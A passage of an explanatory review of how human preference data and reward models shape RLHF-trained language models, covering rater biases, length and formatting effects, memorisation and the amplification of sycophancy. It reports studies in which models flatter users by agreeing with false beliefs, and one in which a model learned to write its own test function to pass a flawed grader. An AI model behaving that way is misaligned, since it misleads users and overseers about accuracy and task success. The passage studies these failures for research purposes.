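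In the second step, the researchers have GPT-5 describe each feature in words. They show it five pairs in which the feature is strong and ask what distinguishes the responses, for example "uses emojis". They then give a smaller model only this description and have it mark which response fits the description better in each of 300 other pairs. If the smaller model's answers don't correlate significantly with the feature's values, they discard the feature.

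Neither of these steps uses the raters' choices, so developers can check what a dataset is able to measure before they pay for any labels. The third step relates each feature to the choices with a logistic regression:

Pr(rater chooses A) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × length difference)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The feature's value is positive if response A has more of it and negative if B does. Because the formula includes the difference in length, β measures how strongly the feature predicts raters' choices in pairs with the same length difference. Movva and colleagues convert β into a change in win rate, which is the regression's estimate of how much more likely raters are to choose a response that has the feature.

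After questions with objectively correct answers were removed from seven datasets, the features predicted raters' choices with an average AUC of 0.67. A reward model trained on the same kind of data reached 0.77, so the features miss part of what is predictable. Some Community Alignment raters had explained their choices in writing. About 60% of these explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair of responses, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

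PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction, to start a conversation about their values, but the model responses varied in different ways. In PRISM, they differed mainly in tone, style and whether they engaged with the question at all. On abortion, one response might give information and another decline to answer. In Community Alignment, the style was fairly consistent and the content varied, such as whether a response discussed social justice or offered practical steps. Movva and colleagues attribute this difference to how the responses were sampled. Models from different companies have different tones and rules about refusing, while a single model asked for diverse values varies its content more than its style. PRISM can therefore show how people feel about evasive answers, while Community Alignment is better suited to showing which values they want an answer to reflect.

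### Opposite preferences in different datasets

The table gives some of the expressed preferences that Movva and colleagues found.

| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
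| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't express an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Raters in HH-RLHF favoured refusing violent or illegal requests, while Chatbot Arena users voted heavily against refusals. The Chatbot Arena feature is broader, covering refusals in general. But when Movva and colleagues looked at response pairs in which that feature was strong, the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, and the other response often contained unsafe content.

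They also compared the datasets on the same features by having a language model label 10,000 examples from each. Flippant jokes raised the win rate in Chatbot Arena and in a dataset built from Reddit votes, but lowered it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone raised the win rate in Chatbot Arena but lowered it in PRISM. Developers often mix several datasets for training, and some of these preferences would then conflict.

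All these results are correlations. Movva and colleagues caution that they can't be sure the features cause the raters' choices, and add that a model can learn the features either way. When the researchers read the examples behind the sustainability result, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. The result may therefore not mean that the raters don't care about the environment, and 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The sampling method may have contributed, because a model asked to represent diverse values may mention values that the user never raised. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalise sustainability everywhere, including in answers to people who ask about it.

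### Agreement with the user

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) explains that people who collect preference data often let raters decide what makes one response better than another, and a reward model then learns the criteria from the raters' choices. Without exact criteria, raters may rely on cues that are quick to judge. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website for comparing models, lists length, a confident tone, emojis and response speed as possible influences on votes. It also warns that some users may not read both responses carefully.

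Agreement with the user may be another such cue. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examines sycophancy, which here means seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with their mistakes. The study used 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness and empathy, and a regression predicted the raters' choices from these features. The regression was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

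Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response raters chose, though not always the strongest. No single feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful responses, so they didn't simply reward flattery, and some of the users whose views the responses matched were presumably right.

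Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated these cases by checking whether each user's claim was valid. A language model graded how much each response agreed with the user, and its judgments of inappropriate agreement matched human experts' about 92% of the time. In the table, the gap is how often the preferred response was more agreeable minus how often it was less agreeable.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
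|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, raters preferred agreement much more strongly when the user had made a valid factual claim than when the user had made an invalid moral one. In Chatbot Arena, users favoured agreement most strongly on invalid moral claims, which is more worrying. Even when raters rightly reward agreement because most users in a dataset make valid claims, a model may learn that agreement is good in general.

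Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the protocols explain part of the difference between datasets. A Chatbot Arena user may pick whatever they personally like, whereas a Community Alignment rater may think more about values. The responses matter too, since the two responses were equally agreeable in 70% of the Community Alignment pairs. If we leave out such ties, raters chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Ties therefore can't explain the whole difference, but the prompts also varied between the datasets and may explain some of the rest.

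### Raters who contradict themselves

A recorded choice may not reflect a settled preference. In *Position*, a paper on whether human feedback measures genuine preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no real opinion about. They looked for the same behaviour in PRISM by finding pairs of ratings that one person had given to nearly identical material. In 136 of 683 pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

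In 44 inconsistent pairs, the prompt, response and model were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of these involved material, such as greetings, on which people would hardly have a preference. In another 14, the person could reasonably have judged the response in more than one way. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model might seem balanced on one reading and evasive on another. These 44 pairs were chosen because their scores disagreed, so they illustrate inconsistency but don't measure how common it is.

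The paper's best-known result comes from another dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half, which would not be expected if inconsistency were harmless noise. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases.

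The shift may also have arisen because a rater who gives almost every prompt a score near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The filter may therefore keep strict raters as well as careful ones, and could discard some lenient but sincere opinions. The raters also scored prompts one at a time, and people may be more consistent when they compare two responses side by side. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

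### Raters' working conditions

Averaging over many raters partly cancels out inconsistent answers, but it does not remove a shift that affects many raters in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful work could cause such a shift. They suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation.

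Their argument rests on a simple model. Suppose a fraction f of the labels comes from raters under strain, and the strain raises their probability of choosing the comforting response by δ. If the probability would otherwise be p₀, the average over all labels is

p₀ + f × δ.

With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, the average rises by 3 points, so an even split becomes 53 to 47. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove this shift. It might also add less information than developers expect, because people who share an employer and a schedule and view the same distressing material may make similar judgments. If 1,000 raters worked in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, their labels would be about as informative as those of 48 independent raters.

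These numbers are illustrative, because Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk did not measure any raters. The evidence of strain they cite comes mainly from content moderators and people who label unsafe material. The same workers may also compare responses, or the comparisons may involve self-harm and abuse, but there is little public evidence about how often either happens.

The hypothesis predicts that raters should favour validating responses more strongly the longer they have been exposed to distressing content. Testing this would require rater records that companies keep private. If raters' choices stayed stable over time, after allowing for changes in topics, models and instructions, that would count against the hypothesis. The paper proposes a pilot study comparing the emotional style of three versions of Tülu 3. The pilot could show whether that style can be measured reliably, but not whether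 raters' working conditions caused it.

### Telling an artifact from a genuine preference

Some of these patterns may be what people want. A Chatbot Arena user who votes against a refusal may sincerely prefer a model that complies. Raters also differ from one another in ways that a cue they all share doesn't easily explain. On average, Community Alignment raters strongly favoured bulleted lists over paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs.

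*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that PRISM's ratings still had some value two years later. The study invited 530 of the original participants back to talk to four models without knowing which was which. They preferred the two models trained on PRISM ratings to a generic model and to one whose prompt included information about the participant. This would be surprising if the original ratings were mostly noise. But the trained models were also wordier, more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. The participants judged the models after short conversations, so the result doesn't show whether they would still be happy with such a model after months of use.

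According to Ghafouri and colleagues, genuine preferences tend to stay stable over time, hold when the wording changes, predict what people do, and fit their related attitudes. Stability is easy to check. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same response 68% of the time. When they had first called a response only slightly better, they chose it again in 17 of 29 cases (59%). The researchers therefore tested models only on comparisons where people had called one response much better.

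Consistent ratings can still contain an artifact. A rater who always skims may choose the longer response every time. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will consistently measure something other than what the developers intended.

Researchers can detect these cases by changing one step of the collection and keeping the others fixed. For example, they could show the same prompts and responses to Chatbot Arena users and to crowd workers following the HH-RLHF instructions. If the two groups still disagreed about refusals, the raters or their instructions would explain the difference. If they agreed, the difference in the original data more likely came from the prompts and responses.

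Researchers can test whether a particular cue affects ratings by using a counterfactual pair, which is two versions of a response that differ only in that cue. To test length, they could ask raters to compare a short answer with a padded version, first at their usual speed and then with more time and help checking the content. If raters stopped preferring the padded version when they read carefully, the original preference would be a product of the rating conditions. To test agreement with the user, researchers could vary whether the user's claim is true. Raters who value accuracy should favor responses that agree with the claim when it is true and correct it when it is false.

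## How a reward model turns uneven labels into a scoring rule

A reward model learns from comparisons between responses, but it has to give each response a score of its own. The usual link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that a rater's choice between responses A and B depends only on the difference between their scores:

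Pr(A chosen) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If response A scores 1 point higher, its chance rises to 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, to 88%. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these chances, so a score has meaning only in comparison with others.

Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average of this loss over all comparisons:

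loss = −log σ(score of chosen response − score of rejected response)

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tried seven other losses on the same data. None produced a higher average score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, though several came within half a point.

### From a choice rate to a score gap

Suppose that the two responses in each pair differ in one feature only. One is a list, the other is prose, and raters choose the list with probability q. If the reward model gives every list the same lead d, its average loss is

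L(d) = −q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d).

The slope of this function is σ(d) − q. Training therefore raises d as long as σ(d) is below q and lowers it when σ(d) is above q. It settles where σ(d) = q, which means

d = ln(q / (1 − q)).

An even split gives a gap of zero. If raters always choose the list, no finite gap is large enough, so d keeps growing as long as training continues.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, which developers have used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two responses was structured, for example as a list, it was the preferred response 65.5% of the time. All else equal, a reward model trained on these labels would score structured responses higher by ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64. For jargon, the rate was 54.4%, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.18.

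Converted to a probability, the lead of 0.64 accurately describes the labels, which favor the structured response in 65.5% of otherwise equal pairs. But when somebody uses the scores to pick the better response, the structured response wins every such pair, and it would also do so with a lead of only 0.18. A slight preference in the labels can therefore become a fixed rule even when the reward model is fitted correctly.

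The overall rate also doesn't show which raters preferred lists, or for which prompts. Every rater could have leaned slightly towards lists, or 65.5% of raters could have always wanted one and the rest never. The preference could also depend on the prompt. Suppose half the prompts ask for instructions, where raters choose the list 90% of the time, and half ask for an opinion, where they choose it 41% of the time. The overall rate is again 65.5%. A reward model that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt would score lists 2.20 higher than prose for instructions and 0.36 lower for opinions. A model that learned a single rule would score lists 0.64 higher in both cases, so it would rank the list first even for opinions, where raters usually chose prose.

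### Why all else is seldom equal

Responses that differ in formatting usually differ in other ways too. Suppose raters ignore formatting and pick the more accurate response 80% of the time. If the response with lists is more accurate in 76% of pairs, raters will choose it about 66% of the time. A reward model that measured accuracy well would give lists no bonus, but one that measured it poorly could lower its loss by adding a bonus, because lists would help predict which response is more accurate.

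*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) reports a theoretical result by Moya and colleagues that includes both routes. They studied DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons, and traced its reliance on an incidental feature to how far the labels favour the feature on average and how strongly the feature correlates with those that matter. Training on ties reduces this reliance. In a useful tie, two responses differ in the incidental feature but are equally good, so q is 50% and the best-fitting gap is zero.

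Raters can choose one kind of response more often even when its average score is lower, because a few very bad responses can pull the average down. Suppose that nine in ten responses that agree with the user score 1, the tenth scores −20, and every response that corrects the user scores 0. Raters who follow the Bradley-Terry formula would choose the agreeing response about 66% of the time, although the average score for agreement is −1.1.

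It isn't clear whose preference the 65.5% in the Skywork data measures. The breakdown by Liu and colleagues shows that people labelled only about 17% of the first version of the dataset, although Bharadwaj and colleagues call the labels human. GPT-4 labelled about 10%, and ArmoRM, an older reward model, labelled the remaining 73%. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested ArmoRM on pairs of responses that were identical except for one kind of formatting. It scored the version with bold text higher in 98% of cases, but the version with a list higher in only 50.5%. If ArmoRM's labels favoured lists in the Skywork data, the reason was probably some other feature of the responses that contained them.

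### Testing five features in isolation

To get closer to equal conditions, Bharadwaj and colleagues built counterfactual pairs for five features, using 100 questions for each: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to strengthen the feature, for instance by adding technical terms, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The test compares the two rewrites with each other because rewriting also changes wording and polish, and the original answer lacks those changes.

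Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited judges online for four of the features, but judged the vagueness pairs themselves because many of those questions required knowledge of language-processing research. They then compared the verdicts with the scores of four reward models trained on the Skywork data, which had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. The table shows how often the judges and the reward models favoured the version with more of the feature.

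| Feature | Reward models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | slightly below people's rate | about 50% |

On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. Disagreement was about 13% for structure, 41% for sycophancy, and over 50% for jargon and vagueness. For jargon, a rule that always scored the plainer version higher would have disagreed with people only about 21% of the time.

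Many of the human majority verdicts were uncertain. After dropping ties and three-way splits, Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate of 71.9% for length, which implies that only about one verdict in six was unanimous. A different three people might have reversed some of the others. For vagueness, more than half of the verdicts were unanimous, so the reward models' disagreement with the human majority there is better evidence of a fault in the models.

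Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the features with the choices on these pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for the reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's. They describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the model's preferences, but the opposite signs matter more than the sizes. The model wasn't just exaggerating a preference these people had, because their choices went slightly against the features on average. However, the +0.36 doesn't show that the features made up a large part of the score, since a small, consistent bonus can decide many pairs that are otherwise close.

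In the training data, responses with jargon won slightly more often than they lost, perhaps because technical terms often came with expert content. But in the counterfactual pairs, the jargon added no content, and people mostly rejected it.

Developers also use general-purpose language models as judges, both to compare systems and to label preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which chose the more sycophantic response roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models did not favor sycophantic responses more than people did. A developer who replaced human raters with these judges could therefore have added a bias toward sycophancy that the human labels lacked. All three judges have since been superseded, and newer ones may behave differently.

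### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to repair the reward models by retraining them on new examples. They took Skywork comparisons in which neither response had a given feature and had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response. Each new example pairs the chosen response with the altered one, and the label still favours the chosen response. Between 500 and 1,000 such examples per feature were enough for the retraining.

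Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. Almost all of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 23 percentage points, and jargon, where it fell by 17. The 3-point fall for length could easily be chance. Disagreement rose by 5 points for structure and 4 for sycophancy, which could also be chance.

The score-gap formula suggests why the method can overshoot. The response with the feature loses in every added example, so q is zero for those examples and training keeps lowering the feature's score. This helps when people dislike the feature. But the reward models had scored structured responses higher about as often as people preferred them, and retraining made the models do so less often than people. Labelling the added examples as ties would have pushed the gap toward zero, which would also have been wrong for structure.

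According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reward models often rely on several correlated incidental features, so correcting for length alone can shift the pressure onto others, such as sycophancy or a confident tone. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained for three features at once. Their reward models then favoured the longer version in 45.2% of pairs, down from 60.1% but still well above the 33.7% of pairs in which people did. For jargon, the rate fell to about 23%, close to people's 20.9%.

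*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a more direct correction. Its reward model scores responses on a list of named behaviours and adds up the scores using fitted weights. A language model, Gemma, produced the labels under a written constitution that discourages sycophancy, yet the fitted weight for sycophancy was positive. The researchers then refitted the model so that undesirable behaviours could not get positive weights. Developers can apply this constraint only to behaviours they have thought to list.

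### How few biased examples are enough

Zhang and colleagues tested whether biased labels cause a reward model's preferences by adding biased examples to a dataset and measuring the effect. The Skywork comparison can't show this because all four models had trained on the same data. Zhang and colleagues started with 71,600 comparisons from which they had removed all responses with bold text or lists. They then added pairs of near-identical responses in which the label favoured the one with the formatting, and trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B on the mixture.

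| Added examples, as a share of the data | Formatted version scored higher: bold | Formatted version scored higher: list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

A share of 0.70% is only about 500 comparisons. These were enough partly because Zhang and colleagues had prepared the data so that the formatting won in every added pair and appeared nowhere else, which left no examples to lower its score. In an ordinary dataset, with thousands of lists in both preferred and rejected responses, 500 biased pairs would probably matter less.

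The reward model trained without any added formatted examples still scored bold text higher in 57.5% of the 200 test pairs. That small excess over 50% may be partly chance, but a reward model can also get a preference from the pretrained language model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on Llama with others built on Gemma by having them score every word or word fragment in the vocabulary as a response. The two groups favoured different values, and the differences matched ones already present in the underlying language models. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models with the same source and amount of preference data. A preference found in a reward model therefore may not come from the labels, and changing the labels, as Zhang and colleagues did, is a better way to test whether it does.

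### Length as a stand-in for quality

Researchers had noticed that language models wrote longer answers after training on human feedback. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the improvement from this training came from length. They trained reward models on three datasets: WebGPT, which contains human judgments of long answers; technical questions from Stack Exchange, labeled using upvotes; and RLCD, which contains replies that a language model wrote to be better or worse. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model against each reward model, and separately against a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length.

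| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label favours the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Win rate after training on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The win rates are against the language model before this training, so 50% would mean no improvement. A reward based only on length did about as well as one learned from tens of thousands of comparisons. The judges were language models prompted to imitate human raters, and they may have favoured long answers. But the training must have changed more than length. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the original model and kept the longest, the win rate for WebGPT was 48%, although these answers were longer than those of the model trained on length alone. The researchers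 suggest that the penalty for drifting from the original model prevented repetitive padding and pushed the model towards more descriptive answers.

WebGPT had the smallest imbalance in its labels but the strongest correlation between reward and length. Its reward model was also the least accurate, at 61.5% on held-out comparisons. Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the two responses' scores for each training pair. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, which means the model had learned little about them. When the model made a confident prediction, right or wrong, it usually favoured the longer response. Length seems to have dominated the reward because the model learned little else from the labels.

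Balancing the data by length removed the correlation with length for WebGPT, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to guessing. For RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62, presumably because length was tied to other features that still predicted the label. More recent work therefore tries to vary length separately from content. For example, Kim, Oh and Lee generate counterfactual pairs designed to do this in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*.

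### What the reward model memorises

If a reward model has learned that longer responses win, it still has to fit the training pairs in which the shorter one won. It can do this by memorising them, as the linear model of Puli and colleagues did with its exceptions. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this for two datasets, PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment. For each dataset they trained 25 reward models on overlapping subsets, so that every comparison was in the training data of 20 models and absent from that of the other five. They kept each person's comparisons together, so the five models had seen nothing else from that rater. The memorisation of a comparison is then

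average Pr(recorded choice), pair in training − average Pr(recorded choice), pair held out.

If the models give the recorded choice an average probability of 95% when trained on it and 35% when not, its memorisation is 0.60. A value near zero can mean that the models learned a rule that covers the pair, or that they failed on it in both cases, so Verhoeven and colleagues also looked at the two averages separately. They trained a small network to predict memorisation from about 84 measured properties of each response, such as length, politeness and emotion, and from the datasets' information about the raters and responses. The network's predictions explained between a third and two-fifths of the variation in memorisation.

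In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which of the 21 language models wrote each response. The reward models were not given this information, but could pick it up from style. They gave higher scores to responses from language models that people generally liked, and relied on this pattern for new comparisons. When someone preferred a response from a less popular model, the reward models tended to get the comparison wrong unless they had trained on it. They also did worse when both responses came from the same model, even on pairs they had trained on, though such responses may simply be harder to tell apart. A popular model's style is a reasonable clue to quality on average, but it doesn't show whether a particular response is good, and it could mislead a reward model that scores responses from a language model outside the original 21.

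In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on comparisons from people with at most a secondary education when those comparisons were held out. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these people's English or in the topics they discussed. Almost all of them had joined in a second recruitment wave, which the dataset's creators had added to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues treat the worse performance as an artifact of how the dataset was built. But the wave and the level of education overlap almost completely, so their effects can't be separated. These raters may have wanted different things from the rest, in which case the reward models failed to learn a real preference that was rare in their training data.

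Length followed the pattern that Singhal and colleagues had described. On new comparisons, the reward models strongly tended to score the longer or more complex response higher, and they had to memorise cases in which people preferred the simpler one. In PRISM, the most memorised comparisons typically had a brief chosen response, sometimes a single word. Refusals followed a similar pattern, with the reward models tending to score the response that complied higher.

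Verhoeven and colleagues also found that memorisation was strongest for comparisons in which people had a clear preference. They consider this a waste, because a good reward model should get obvious cases right from general rules and memorise only the difficult ones. For PRISM, part of this result comes from their training method, which required a larger score gap where the rater had given very different scores. However, the pattern also appeared for Community Alignment, where they had no such requirement.

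The reward models probably memorised more than they would in normal use, because they were trained on the data for three passes although their held-out accuracy was best after one. The links with length, response model and recruitment wave are associations, as the researchers did not vary any of these to test its effect. The main reward model had only 1 billion parameters. Verhoeven and colleagues repeated a reduced version of the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model and found closely matching results, with slightly more memorisation. They draw no conclusions about models with more than 10 billion parameters.

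## How training against the reward model enlarges the effect

Training a policy against a reward model can turn a slight preference among raters into something the policy does almost every time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the conditions under which this happens. The paper is about agreement with a user's false beliefs, but the mathematics applies to any behaviour.

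### The objective and its solution

For each prompt x, a policy π gives every possible response y a probability, π(y | x). Training searches for the policy that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base).

Here π_base is the base policy, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from it:

KL(π ‖ π_base) = sum over all responses of π(y | x) × ln[π(y | x) / π_base(y | x)].

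The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy puts more probability on responses that the base policy rarely gives. A larger optimisation strength β makes the penalty for divergence smaller, so training pushes harder towards high reward. Some papers instead multiply the penalty by β, so a larger value means weaker optimisation.

The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

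π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × e^(β × reward) / Z.

The solution multiplies each response's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then divides by Z, the average of e^(β × reward) over the base policy's responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. For any policy, the objective equals a fixed number minus 1/β times that policy's divergence from the solution. A divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the policy matches the solution. Real training only approximates this result, because it adjusts a network's weights in small steps and may stop early.

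### A 60% preference in numbers

Suppose a user states a false belief, the base policy agrees with it 30% of the time, and the reward depends only on whether a response agrees. If raters prefer agreement 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry score gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β. At β = 1, the odds rise from 30:70 to 45:70, so the trained policy agrees 39% of the time.

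Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by sampling N responses from the base policy and keeping the one with the highest score. In this example, best-of-N sampling returns an agreeing response whenever at least one of the N samples agrees, which happens with probability 1 − 0.7^N. The table shows how often the user gets an agreeing response under each method.

| Raters prefer agreement | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 | Best of 4 | Best of 8 |
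|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 22% | 5% | 0.7% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 51% of the time | 31% | 34% | 39% | 76% | 94% |
| 60% of the time | 39% | 76% | 96% | 76% | 94% |

In the bottom row, the policy agrees 60% of the time at a β of about 3.1, which matches how often the raters preferred agreement. Stronger optimisation pushes the rate above 60%, because more agreement still raises the average reward. The top row shows the same process in reverse: when raters lean towards corrections, training makes agreement rarer than it was in the base policy.

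If scores depended only on agreement, best-of-N sampling would give the same result for a 51% preference as for a 60% one, because it uses only the ranking of the scores. In practice, scores also depend on other qualities, which are often the reason a sample scores highest, so agreement rises more slowly with N. Under the KL-regularised objective, these other qualities don't change the factor of 1.5^β as long as they vary independently of agreement.

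The β values in the table are not typical settings. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so a β value means little without the scale of the rewards.

### When a behaviour grows

The covariance theorem of Shapira and colleagues covers rewards that depend on many things at once. Let g be 1 if a response shows some behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Training changes the frequency of the behaviour by

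Cov(g, e^(β × reward)) / Z,

where the covariance is taken over the base policy's responses to that prompt. It is positive if responses that show the behaviour have a higher average multiplier than those that don't. So a behaviour grows exactly when it is over-represented among the base policy's high-reward responses, with the highest rewards counting most. For a behaviour with base probability p, the change can also be written as

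p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average multiplier for responses that show the behaviour and m₀ is the average for the rest. In the example with β = 5, m₁ is 1.5⁵, or 7.59, and m₀ is 1. That makes Z equal to 2.98 and the change 0.3 × 0.7 × 6.59 / 2.98, or 46 percentage points, which takes agreement from 30% to 76%.

Best-of-N sampling has a matching formula, N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. When N is large, U^(N−1) gives significant weight only to the highest-scoring responses.

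When optimisation is weak, the change is roughly β × p × (1 − p) × the difference in average reward. For β = 1 this gives 8.5 points, close to the exact 9.1. Under stronger optimisation, average reward can predict the change poorly, as Shapira and colleagues show with a counterexample. Suppose, for example, that every agreeing response scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% are excellent and score 3. Agreement has the higher average reward, and it rises from 30% to 37% of responses at β = 1 but falls to 13% at β = 2. It falls because the multiplier at β = 2 is about 403 for the excellent corrections and 7.4 for agreement.

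Training can also increase a behavior that has a lower average reward. In the earlier example, nine in ten agreeing responses scored 1 and the tenth scored −20, so agreement averaged less than correction. Any β above about 0.09 would still make agreement more common, because the probability of the responses that scored −20 can't fall below zero, while the other nine in ten gain probability.

### Behaviours the base policy never produces

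If the base policy never shows a behaviour, p is zero and so is the change, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero and best-of-N sampling can't select a response that never appears. The formula also gives no change at p = 1. Shapira and colleagues point out that a base policy that is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, leaves almost nothing to amplify. The largest shifts occur where the base policy shows the behaviour only some of the time.

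Training can amplify a behaviour that is rare in the base policy, but not one that is absent. If the base policy agrees once in 1,000 responses, the 60% preference raises this to about 0.8% at β = 5 and 5.5% at β = 10. Language models assign almost any text at least a tiny probability, so a measured rate of zero is only limited reassurance.

For example, in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems with a flawed grader. The model could write its own test function, and the grader gave full marks if that function ran without an error, even when the solution was wrong. The model exploited this flaw in 0.0% of its evaluated responses before training and in 42–55% after training without a KL penalty. It had presumably discovered the exploit during its many attempts in training, and the reward reinforced this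 behavior.

Adding an ordinary KL penalty kept the rate at 0.0%, but it also held back the intended learning. Accuracy on the problems was 38.0% before training, 45.4% after training without the penalty and 40.7% with it, though results varied by several points between runs. The penalty applies to every departure from the base policy, so lowering β to prevent amplification can also limit useful changes.

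### Testing the prediction on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement with a false belief, using factual questions from a test set that Sharma and colleagues built. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer and adds "but I'm really not sure". In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's position and 64 that put accuracy first, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models trained on human comparisons.

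Agreement scored higher on average than correction for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. This share was slightly larger when the user challenged the model's answer, and similar across all three reward models, which ranged from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. These reward models favoured the correction on most prompts, and a single figure for "sycophancy bias" would not show the minority where they favoured agreement.

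The researchers then sampled responses from a version of Llama 3 that had not yet been trained on a reward, and applied best-of-N selection. As N grew, sycophantic answers became more common on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and less common on the others. This matches the theorem's prediction, but the test is not very demanding, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers. It does show that a gap measured on one language model's responses carried over to another's.

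A version of the same Llama model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall, even though most of the gaps favoured correction. This could happen if agreement rose more on the minority of prompts where the gap favoured agreement than it fell on the rest.

The measured gaps may also be confounded. Shapira and colleagues obtained the two kinds of response by instructing the generating model either to support the user or to be accurate. The supportive responses may also have been warmer or more assertive, and the researchers did not control for length or intensity of sentiment. Some of the 30–40% may therefore reflect a preference for that style.

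### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

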